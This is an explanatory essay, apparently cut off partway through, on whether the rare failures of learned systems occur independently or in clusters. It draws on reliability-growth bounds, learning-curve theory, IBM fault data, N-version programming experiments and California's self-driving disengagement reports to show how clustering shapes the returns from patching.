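# Do the Rare Failures of Learned Systems Occur Independently or in Clusters?

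## What independent and clustered failures would each imply for patching

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots are learned systems, as are large parts of the software in self-driving cars. These systems tend to work well on ordinary inputs and fail occasionally on unusual ones. Their developers collect the failures from tests and customers, change the system in response and release it again. Much of the engineering that turns a demonstration into a product consists of repeating this process.

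How much repeated patching can improve a system depends on whether its failures are separate faults or symptoms of a smaller number of shared causes. If they are separate, each repair removes only one. If they share causes, a repair that fixes a cause removes many failures at once, while a repair that only covers a symptom leaves a cause that can produce more failures. Reliability engineers studied this question for ordinary software long before neural networks were widely used, and their mathematics applies to learned systems with few changes.

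A failure mode, such as driving past a ramp-closure sign, is a kind of failure with one describable trigger. The long tail is the set of modes that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining failure rate. A common cause is one underlying defect or condition that produces several failures or several modes. For example, a car that recognizes temporary road signs poorly could miss both ramp closures and detours. A patch is a change developers make in response to observed failures, such as rewriting code, adding a rule, filtering outputs or training the model further. Exposure is the amount of use over which developers count failures, measured in miles, queries or hours of work.

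The number of failure modes depends partly on how engineers classify failures. An engineer can class a collision with a parked fire engine under fire engines, emergency vehicles or large stationary objects, but this choice does not change the effect of a patch. After a patch for fire engines, developers can test whether the car also handles school buses better, which played no part in the repair. If it does, the patch has generalised, and the two modes probably share a cause. If it does not, the causes may be separate, or the patch may have fixed only a symptom.

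### Clustering across inputs, in time and across copies

Clustering across inputs means that one defect makes one model fail on many different inputs. This kind of clustering matters most directly for patching because it determines how many failures a single repair could prevent.

Failures cluster in time when they bunch together on the calendar or within a session, for example during a snowstorm, after a faulty release, or in the hour after a program makes an early mistake and keeps building on it. Statisticians detect this as overdispersion, which is more variation in the counts than independent events at a steady rate would produce. Clustering may leave the long-run failure rate unchanged, but it makes the rate harder to estimate from a count. With a hundred independent failures, the estimate has a standard error of about 10%. A hundred failures in ten bursts of ten carry roughly as much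 information as ten independent events, so the standard error is above 30%. A developer who patches after a bad week and then sees a quiet one may credit the patch when the burst had simply ended.

Clustering across copies or models means several systems fail on the same input. Copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make them all fail. Separately trained models may also share faults if their developers used similar data. Suppose two systems check each other and each fails on one case in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same case about once in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both miss about one case in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Identical copies are easier to patch, though, because a failure in one car can lead to a repair in the whole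 fleet.

### What "linear returns" could mean

People who expect linear returns from patching may mean different things. Some expect a constant number of fixes per unit of effort, such as twenty faults closed every month. Others expect the failure rate to drop by a constant amount, from ten failures per thousand tasks to nine and then to eight, so that ten such steps would bring it to zero. Others expect each nine to take the same effort. A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 99% success to 99.9%, so the rate would fall exponentially and never reach zero. But a team can close twenty faults every month while the failure rate hardly changes, if customers would have met those faults only once in a century. "Effort" can also mean either the miles a car must drive before a fault appears or the engineers' labour in repairing it.

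In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that getting from a demonstration to a product is a "march of nines", and that "Every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He loosely recalled that his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla, with more still to go. He also said that a product in contact with reality faces "pockets of behavior that need patching". Karpathy gave no failure counts and did not say how he measured work, so his claim, though specific, is a practitioner's rule of thumb.

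A more pessimistic argument is that a complicated system can fail in too many ways to fix one at a time. Suppose that a car has 100 subsystems and that, once the easy faults are gone, the remaining failures come from unforeseen interactions among six of them. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, or 100^6 (a trillion) combinations if order counts and a subsystem can appear twice. If 30% of the failures are of this sort, and repairing one leaves the others in place, no team can repair them all, or even drive far enough to find most of them. An insurer can run into the same trouble. It may learn to prevent the kinds of fire that happen every year or every decade, and so prevent 95% of all fires, but still be bankrupted by a rarer kind. On this view, most of a self-driving car's value depends on eliminating rare failures, because a car that needs rescuing on one trip in a hundred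 saves its owner little, and repairing failures as they turn up will never eliminate enough of them.

The weak step in this argument is inferring the combined frequency of failures from the number of possible failures. A billion possible interactions matter only if their rates add up to a significant total, and they may not, so the argument needs a premise about how failure rates are distributed over the modes. Failures of immature systems can also look more ordinary, as when a car mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. And large technology companies do build very complex software by shipping it with bugs and fixing the ones that turn up, although few of those bugs could kill anyone.

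### Independent modes

Suppose that mode i turns up at a constant average rate λᵢ per unit of exposure, and that developers remove it completely the first time they see it, without touching any other mode. After exposure t, the chance that mode i has not yet turned up is exp(−λᵢ·t), the standard formula for seeing no event when events arrive at random at a steady rate. A mode that has not turned up still contributes λᵢ to the failure rate, and one that has turned up contributes nothing. The expected remaining failure rate is therefore

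R(t) = Σ λᵢ·exp(−λᵢ·t)

Expected values add even when the quantities are correlated, so the formula still holds when a storm triggers several failure modes on the same day. It does require that each repair works and doesn't affect the other modes.

Suppose a car has 1,000 independent failure modes, each occurring once per million miles on average, and each is repaired after its first failure. The car initially fails about once per 1,000 miles. After t million miles, the expected failure rate is 1,000·exp(−t) per million miles, so each nine of reliability, a tenfold drop in the failure rate, takes ln 10, or about 2.3, million miles. This fits Karpathy's pattern of constant work per nine if work is measured in miles. It does not fit if work is measured in repairs, because the first nine takes 900 repairs, the second 90 and the third nine. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount,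 one failure per million miles, but the number of repairs per mile falls steeply as fewer modes remain.

Equal rates are a special case, and there is little reason to expect them. Let the density of modes with rate λ instead be proportional to λ^(−1−a), where a lies between 0 and 1. Each step down to modes that are ten times rarer then brings 10^a times as many of them. At a = 0.5 that means about three times as many modes, each a tenth as frequent, so that each step adds about a third as much to the failure rate as the step before. The total is finite but the supply of modes never runs out. With an integral in place of the sum, and with t long enough for the commonest modes to have gone,

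R(t) ∝ ∫ λ·λ^(−1−a)·exp(−λ·t) dλ ∝ t^(−(1−a))

because the substitution u = λ·t takes the power of t outside the integral and leaves a constant behind.

At a = 0.5, the failure rate falls as one over the square root of exposure, so each additional nine of reliability requires 100 times as much exposure. A car that fails once per 1,000 miles after a million miles of testing will fail once per 10,000 miles after 100 million, and once per 100,000 miles after 10 billion. Every failure in this model is a new mode and leads to one repair, so the total number of repairs grows from about 2,000 to 20,000 to 200,000. The exposure multiplier for each nine rises steeply with a, from about 18 at a = 0.2 to 100,000 at a = 0.8.

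The failure modes in this example are independent by construction, every repair succeeds and no repair does harm, yet each nine still takes far more miles and repairs than the last. Independence alone is therefore not enough for linear returns, which is close to a point the safety engineer Philip Koopman has made about the heavy tail in self-driving. Karpathy's rule could still hold for a while despite such a tail. A company whose fleet multiplied its cumulative mileage by ten every two years would gain a nine every four years at a = 0.5, and its engineers might well experience that as steady progress. The rule would hold only as long as mileage kept growing at that pace.

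### A bound that needs only the number of faults

Developers seldom know the distribution of failure rates across faults in advance. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a bound on a program's expected failure rate that doesn't require it, and Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, repeated and extended the derivation. A fault with a very high rate has almost certainly shown itself by time t, and a fault with a very low rate hardly matters, so the worst fault has a rate in between. A fault with rate λ contributes λ·exp(−λ·t) to the expected failure rate at time t. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this contribution is greatest at λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected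 failure rate of at most N/(e·t).

For 1,000 faults and a million miles, the bound is 368 failures per million miles, or about one every 2,700 miles. The car with equal rates reaches the bound at a million miles, because each of its modes then has the worst possible rate, and its failure rate is below the bound both earlier and later. Because the bound falls as 1/t, guaranteeing one more nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles. With a power-law tail, the failure rate can fall more slowly than 1/t because the number of modes isn't finite, and the longer the car drives, the more modes there are with rates near 1/t. With any finite list of faults, the failure rate must eventually fall faster than it does with the power-law tail.

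The guarantee is also less reassuring when the target is strict. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that meeting a requirement of one failure per billion hours could take up to 10^9·N/e hours of prior operation and correction, which is 368 million hours for a single fault. The bound also requires that removing one fault does not change the rates of the others, that the mix of inputs stays the same, that no two faults overlap, and that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The last condition is easy to relax. If a fault has to cause d failures before engineers correct it, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). A repair that introduces a new fault is a bigger problem, and so is a change in use, as when a car company enters a new city or people find new things to ask of a chatbot.

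Branching plausibly explains why the rates of independent faults differ so widely in conventional programs. A computer reaches a given line of code only after a series of branches, and the chance of getting there is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many random factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The execution rates of its code blocks fitted a log-normal well, except at the peak and the extremes, and the failure rates of its known faults were close to log-normal. An earlier analysis that they cite found that a log-normal fitted Adams's IBM bug data better than the power law Adams had used.

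The spread of such a log-normal distribution, σ, ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5 for a handful of IBM and Stratus operating systems. At σ = 3, a fault one standard deviation above the median is twenty times as frequent as the median fault. The log-normal assumption also gives a tighter bound, N/(√(2π)·σ·t), which at σ = 3 is 133 failures per million miles instead of 368.

### A thousand modes in fifty clusters

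Now suppose the 1,000 modes, each still occurring once per million miles, form 50 clusters of 20, each with a single cause. If engineers trace every failure to its cause and remove it, the repair after a cluster's first failure eliminates all 20 modes. After t million miles, the remaining failure rate is 1,000·exp(−20·t) per million miles. It falls tenfold every 115,000 miles, and 50 repairs eliminate all 1,000 modes.

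If developers repair only the symptom, the 19 other modes with the same cause remain. The car then needs 2.3 million miles per nine and 1,000 repairs in all, just as it would if the modes were unrelated. The failure log alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer who never looks for the common cause will miss the chance to repair all 20 modes at once and not know it.

Repairs can also add failure modes. If every second symptom repair adds one new mode of the same frequency, each repair removes a net half a mode on average, and the exposure needed to gain each nine of reliability doubles. Shared components increase the possible damage, because a clumsy change to a component that many behaviours depend on may create a whole new cluster. If one symptom repair in twenty creates a cluster of 20 modes, repairs add as many modes as they remove on average.

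| Effect of a repair | Average change in number of modes | Miles per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the common cause | −20 | 115,000 |
| Removes one symptom | −1 | 2.3 million |
| Removes one symptom; half the time adds one new mode | −0.5 | 4.6 million |
| Removes one symptom; one time in twenty opens a new cluster of 20 | 0 | no progress |

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, 2026) makes the best-developed case for fixing the causes of failures. It criticises the "reactive flywheel", in which developers log an error, gather similar data, retrain and wait for the next error. It proposes that developers first use sources such as safety requirements and driving handbooks to map the conditions that the task demands, which it calls a "test space". They then place each observed error on the map and improve how the model handles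 the whole condition around it, such as yielding to public service vehicles.

Their model is a version of the fifty-cluster example in which repairs sometimes fail. There are M scenarios in K equal groups, and in each round the system meets one of the M at random, whether or not it still fails there. A symptom repair fixes one scenario and succeeds with probability p_R, while a group repair fixes a whole group and succeeds with probability p_P. Fixing every scenario takes (M/p_R)·H(M) rounds on average with symptom repairs and (K/p_P)·H(K) with group repairs, where H(M) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The sum appears because, as in the coupon collector's problem, the fewer failures remain, the longer it takes on average to meet one at random.

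For 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, with success probabilities of 0.5 for symptom repairs and 0.33 for group repairs (values from one of the paper's illustrations), the formulas give about 15,000 rounds by symptom and about 680 by group. Group repairs would still finish first as long as they succeeded more than about 3% as often as symptom repairs. The backlog of seen but unfixed errors peaks at about 250 with symptom repairs and about 36 with group repairs.

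These results show the harm of ignoring clusters if clusters exist. They cannot show that a real system's failures are clustered, or that the groups an engineer maps match the ones inside the model. The theorems also assume that repairing a symptom never helps with a neighbouring scenario, which would have to be tested in a learned system. Chang and colleagues' main example is weak evidence. They infer that developers patched a failure to stop for fire engines after a fatal crash in 2023, because no further fire-engine crashes came to light. They then cite a failure with a parked school bus in 2025 as proof that the patch did not generalise. But the news reports they cite concern two different Tesla products, Autopilot in the crash and FSD with the bus, and the bus incident was a test in which the car knocked down child-sized dummies.

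They concede that reactive repair may be enough where errors are few enough to list, where failures form no meaningful groups (K close to M), or where a group repair is orders of magnitude harder than a local one. They also leave out catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills, because they assume it affects both policies uniformly. That assumption may not hold, since a repair broad enough to change how the car handles all public service vehicles alters more of the system than a repair for fire engines, and so could damage more of its existing skills.

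### Why trained systems might have long tails

A neural network has no tree of branches like a conventional program's, so a long tail in its failures needs another explanation, usually one that starts with the training data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses one of the simplest possible learners, which memorises the label of every item it has seen and fails on every item it has not. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is Σ θᵢ·(1−θᵢ)^n, which is essentially the patching formula with examples in place of miles. If all items are equally common, the error decays exponentially. If their frequency falls with rank as i^(−(α+1)), a Zipf distribution like that of words in a text, the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). The case α = 1 corresponds to a = 0.5 in the patching model. For this simple learner, patching is the same process as training, and it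 continues with the rarer failures that training has left.

Feldman (2019) reached a similar picture in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* while explaining why accurate classifiers memorise odd and even mislabelled examples. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare, such as birds of one species in one kind of setting. A learner may be unable to predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member. With n training examples, whether memorising a single example helps depends on the subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, much as faults with a rate near 1/t are the worst case for Bishop and Bloomfield.

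In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples are drawn from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 items, and about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes. The theory assumes that rare subpopulations make up a substantial share of the data and that a learner cannot tell useful rare examples from noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

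Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to skills rather than examples. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units, or quanta, each either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the k-th quantum helps on a share of inputs proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If learning a quantum takes some minimum number of examples, the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)) with the size D of the training set, and the loss (the error measure that training minimises) approaches its floor as D^(−α/(α+1)), which has the same exponent as Hutter's result. Each unlearned quantum is then one or more failure modes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds a scaling law on the same argument, assumes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills,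 so repetition would not fix these failures.

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on data they had made to fit it, a set of 500 small logic tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task rather abruptly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly. Language models showed this pattern less clearly. Across model sizes in the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens (words or pieces of words) dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues call the predictions that improved at several sizes polygenic, a term from genetics, because they think several quanta (discrete skills) contribute to each. If that is right, the causes of a language model's failures overlap, so the failures do not divide neatly into clusters with one cause each, and learning one missing skill would help a little on a great many inputs.

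The quantization model's numerical forecasts also need care, partly because they are forecasts of loss, not of failure rates. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured across model sizes, their formula for data implies that cutting the reducible part of the loss tenfold would take about 10^13 times as much data. That estimate is probably too high, because *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and the model predicts the same exponent for training steps as for data.

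*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with one in which layered hidden rules generate the data. In the layered model, the learning curve is S-shaped. Error stays high until the training set reaches a critical size, then falls steeply. The critical size grows exponentially with the number of layers. Failures in this model tend to disappear together because they share causes, which are the rules the network has not yet inferred. A developer who extrapolated from the flat early part of the curve would badly underestimate how much additional data could reduce error.

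*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) contains the most discouraging calculation. It comes from Mobileye, which has a stake in the matter because it sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The paper starts from the fact that ordinary driving often allows more than one correct action, while the recording contains only one. Common scenes therefore add random noise to training, which can overwhelm the signal from a rare scene. For a scene with probability p, the signal grows in proportion to p·T over T training steps and the noise in proportion to √T, so learning the scene takes on the order of 1/p² steps. A scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times the data, whereas Hutter's memorising learner needs only ten times as much. For the tail that corresponds to a = 0.5, error falls as T^(−1/4), so each additional nine of reliability takes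 10,000 times the data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived this result for a small network with one hidden layer, on invented data in which 90% of the examples are of a single type labelled by coin flip. They conjecture that deeper networks fare worse, and the article ends by directing readers to Mobileye's own workaround. The calculation also assumes that rare scenes appear in training at their natural frequency. A developer who patches a failure by gathering or simulating more examples of it changes that frequency. If the required data grow as 1/p², where p is the scene's frequency, showing the network a rare scene ten times as often cuts the training it needs by a factor of 100.

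## Bugs in conventional software

Conventional software, whose faults engineers have counted for decades, comes closest to having separate faults that developers can remove one at a time. A bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and an engineer who can reproduce the failure can usually find and rewrite those lines without changing the rest of the program. Even so, the returns from fixing bugs diminish steeply, mainly because some bugs cause failures thousands of times as often as others.

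### The faults in nine IBM products

In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published a study of several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used programs. Adams estimated how long one customer would run a program, on average, before meeting each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarised the results in eight classes.

| Average time before one customer meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
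|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but account for 2.9% of the failures a typical customer would see. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and account for 53.7% of the failures. The nine products included an operating system, a compiler and a database, yet in each one the rarest class held between 31% and 34% of the faults. IBM could learn of such rare faults only because so many customers ran the same program. If one customer would meet a fault once in 5,000 years, a thousand customers would meet it about once every five years.

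Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes, which customers install before a fault has affected them, comes from fixing a few frequent faults that turn up early in a program's life. After hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to leave most of the remaining faults alone until they caused a problem, because installing a fix takes work and the fix may contain a new error.

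Cobb and Mills argued that testers who try to exercise every path through a program are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does, while testers who imitate customers find faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. They calculated that fixing a fault found by imitating customers lengthens the time between failures more than twenty times as much as fixing one found by exercising paths. Developers who patch the faults customers report get the same advantage, so their early patches will reduce failures much more than their later ones.

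The table also gives a rough check on the power-law tail. Neighbouring classes differ about 3.2-fold in frequency, so under a power law with a fixed value of a, the number of faults would grow by the same factor with each step towards rarer faults. In Adams's data this factor shrinks from about 2.5 at the frequent end to 1.2 at the rare end, which means the value of a falls from about 0.8 to 0.15. The factor also shrinks under a log-normal distribution, which fits the evidence that Bishop and Bloomfield cite for that distribution.

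### Testing time and the next failure

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing. Let E be the chance that the next test fails after t random tests, and N the number of bugs left. If engineers remove the responsible bug after every failure, N falls at the rate E. The sum N + E·t then changes at the rate −E + E + t·dE/dt = t·dE/dt, which is negative because E falls as bugs are removed. The sum starts at N₀, the initial number of bugs, and never exceeds it, so E is at most N₀/t. Bishop and Bloomfield, working at about the same time, derived the bound N₀/(e·t), which is tighter by a factor of e.

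Brady and colleagues also argue that in a large system E·t stays close to a constant k throughout the practical range, where tests far outnumber bugs but are far fewer than the possible inputs. The failure rate is then about k/t, and the average time between failures, t/k, grows only in proportion to testing time. The number of bugs left falls as N₀ − k·ln t, so every tenfold increase in testing time removes the same number of bugs, about 2.3·k.

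The claim that E·t settles at a constant is less secure than the bound. Under the argument, k could still be zero, in which case the failure rate would eventually fall much faster than 1/t, as it does when all the bugs are equally frequent. Brady and colleagues dismiss that case for large systems because such systems are known to be very hard to debug. Otherwise they rely on Adams's data. A failure rate of k/t requires equal numbers of bugs in each tenfold band of frequency (a = 0), and Adams's classes do approach equal size among the rarest bugs. But this trend may be partly an artefact, since the rarest bugs are the least likely to have been found.

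Like Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the model assumes that the mix of inputs stays fixed and that every fault is corrected promptly. It also requires enough bugs for averages to be meaningful. The fixed mix is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Brady, whose company sold software to investment banks, and his two coauthors had seen debugging teams make rapid progress and then reach diminishing returns. The next tester would soon find important bugs, because the first team had made the program reliable for the kinds of inputs it tended to test.

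Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured more directly how much computing power it takes to find new bugs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program randomly generated or altered inputs until it crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzers found roughly the same number of additional bugs. Adding machines was much more effective for finding the same bugs again. With 512 machines, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to produce as many crashes as one machine had produced in almost six hours.

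Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing the times recorded in single-machine runs by 512, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly. The speed-up for known bugs therefore follows from this calculation. The result for new bugs describes how discovery changes over time, with a fuzzer finding about as many new bugs between the second hour and the fourth as between the first and the second. This loosely matches the logarithmic pattern that Brady and colleagues predict. One of the fuzzers stops at a program's first crash, so its counts reflect how hard it is to crash many different programs and provide little evidence about successive bugs in a single program.

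Within individual programs, code coverage (the share of the code that the inputs run) mostly grew at the same logarithmic pace or more slowly. In the network tool Wireshark, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In the XML parser libxml2, however, coverage suddenly began growing faster partway through.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If reliability grows only as fast as testing time, testing cannot achieve the highest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the output. If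 the versions fail independently, two of them will seldom be wrong at once.

In 1984, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They described the experiment in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and it produced 241 true-or-false results for each input. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

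Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The gap is much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, compared with less than one expected under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

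Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

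*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines θ(x) as the proportion of all programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the mean of θ². If failures were independent, it would be the square of the mean of θ. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who never communicate will produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

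Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that half of all programs fail on any given hard input, and that no program fails on the other inputs. A typical program then fails on one input in 2,000. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in 4 million, but here both fail on one in 4,000. A majority vote among three programs does not help, because the majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs, just as a single program is. If more than half of all programs failed on each hard input, voting would make failures more common.

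Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process". They said the programmers were students on a course, the task was small, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment, which used a stricter process, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

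Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They noted that their programs failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because many of the faults behind their joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The programs had difficulty with the same inputs even when their faults differed. The UCLA group had not tested for statistical independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics did, using 20 programs written with methods close to those the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence. This evidence answers the charge of sloppy programming fairly well, but it doesn't show how large the excess of joint failures would be on other tasks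 or among professionals. Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about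 173.

A program's bugs are no harder to fix when other programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 faults and could switch on the corrections selectively.

### Faulty repairs, and repair by retraining

Repairs to software sometimes fail or add new bugs. Brady and colleagues mention a version of their equation, credited to Adams, in which 100 corrections remove a net 85 bugs. For a car with 1,000 equally frequent failure modes, this would raise the exposure needed for each nine only from 2.3 million miles to 2.7 million. Cobb and Mills give a much more pessimistic account of the same research, writing that Adams traced each failure to its origin and found that most came from attempts to fix other failures.

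The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 15 corrections in every 100 added a bug, most bugs would still date from the original programming, and repairs could cause most failures only if the bugs they introduced caused failures unusually often. Cobb and Mills were also arguing for their own method, Cleanroom engineering, in which programmers prove their code correct instead of debugging it. The lower figure is therefore safer to use. Brady and colleagues add that many professional developers rerun automated tests after each change and so catch new bugs quickly, at least in the code the tests cover.

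Developers can also rerun tests on a retrained model, but they cannot limit the effects of the change as a programmer can. Training alters weights that the model also uses on other inputs, so a repair for one failure may reduce others or cause new ones. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound and the argument of Brady and colleagues both assume that a repair removes one fault without affecting the rest. Developers have to check this assumption each time they retrain a model.

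The cause of a failure is also harder to find in a learned system. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around unreliable models, gives the example of image classifiers that mistake dogs in snow for wolves because they learned to use the background. It also describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. Its developers could add pictures of wheelchair users and retrain it, but they could not tell from its weights whether it would also recognise a unicyclist.

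One of Knight and Leveson's students typed y[i] instead of y[j], which made the program fail 1,297 times in a million tests. An engineer who reads that line can see which calculation is wrong and why the correction works.

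## California's disengagement reports

Companies that develop self-driving cars usually keep their failure records private, but California requires them to disclose some. Since 2014, every company that tests such cars on the state's public roads has had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual list of disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The companies kept changing their software over this period, so the lists give a rough idea of how much years of driving and repair have reduced failures.

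### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as an exit from autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what ended autonomous mode (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the cause, in language a non-technical reader could follow. It also reported how many autonomous miles each car drove each month.

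The count therefore depended on the judgement of both the test driver, who decided on the spot whether safety required a takeover, and the company, which decided afterwards which takeovers met the definition. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and a dangerous manoeuvre is not counted if the driver lets it pass. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the department later abandoned these reports, describes the rule as covering any exit from autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's own text is narrower, and companies may also have interpreted it differently.

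*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that in 2020 Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Toyota drove 2.4. Driving ability can't plausibly explain a 12,000-fold difference, so Toyota was probably testing something different or counting more of its takeovers. Waymo itself objected that its tests involved different vehicles, software, places and aims, so a year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

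The DMV also warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. They also leave out systems that a human must supervise constantly, such as Tesla's, which are below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale.

### Rates that got worse

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles …*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the DMV's data to calculate disengagement rates for three companies. The table lists these rates with Crowe's figures for earlier years. Each reporting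 year ends in November.

| Miles per disengagement | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 29,945 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,596 | 1,627 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2,022 | 5,034 | 646 |

Nuro's disengagement rate worsened most sharply in 2025. In 2024 its cars disengaged 103 times in 210,544 miles, or once every 2,044 miles. In 2025 they disengaged 244 times in 157,561 miles, about three times as often per mile. Waymo's cars also disengaged more often per mile in 2025 than in 2020. Consumer Watchdog reports that Waymo's 2025 rate was an improvement on 2024, so the 2024 rate must have been even worse.

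Neither change proves that the software deteriorated. Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a company that tests a new vehicle or moves to harder streets can expect more disengagements even while its software improves. Reliability-growth theories require a fixed mix of inputs, which is unrealistic here because a company learns little by driving the same easy roads again.

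### Estimating a trend from individual disengagements

Annual averages also hide changes within the year, but since December 2017 the reports have given the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the first two years of dated reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, the four companies that tested most. Their 482 cars drove about 4.3 million miles and disengaged 479 times.

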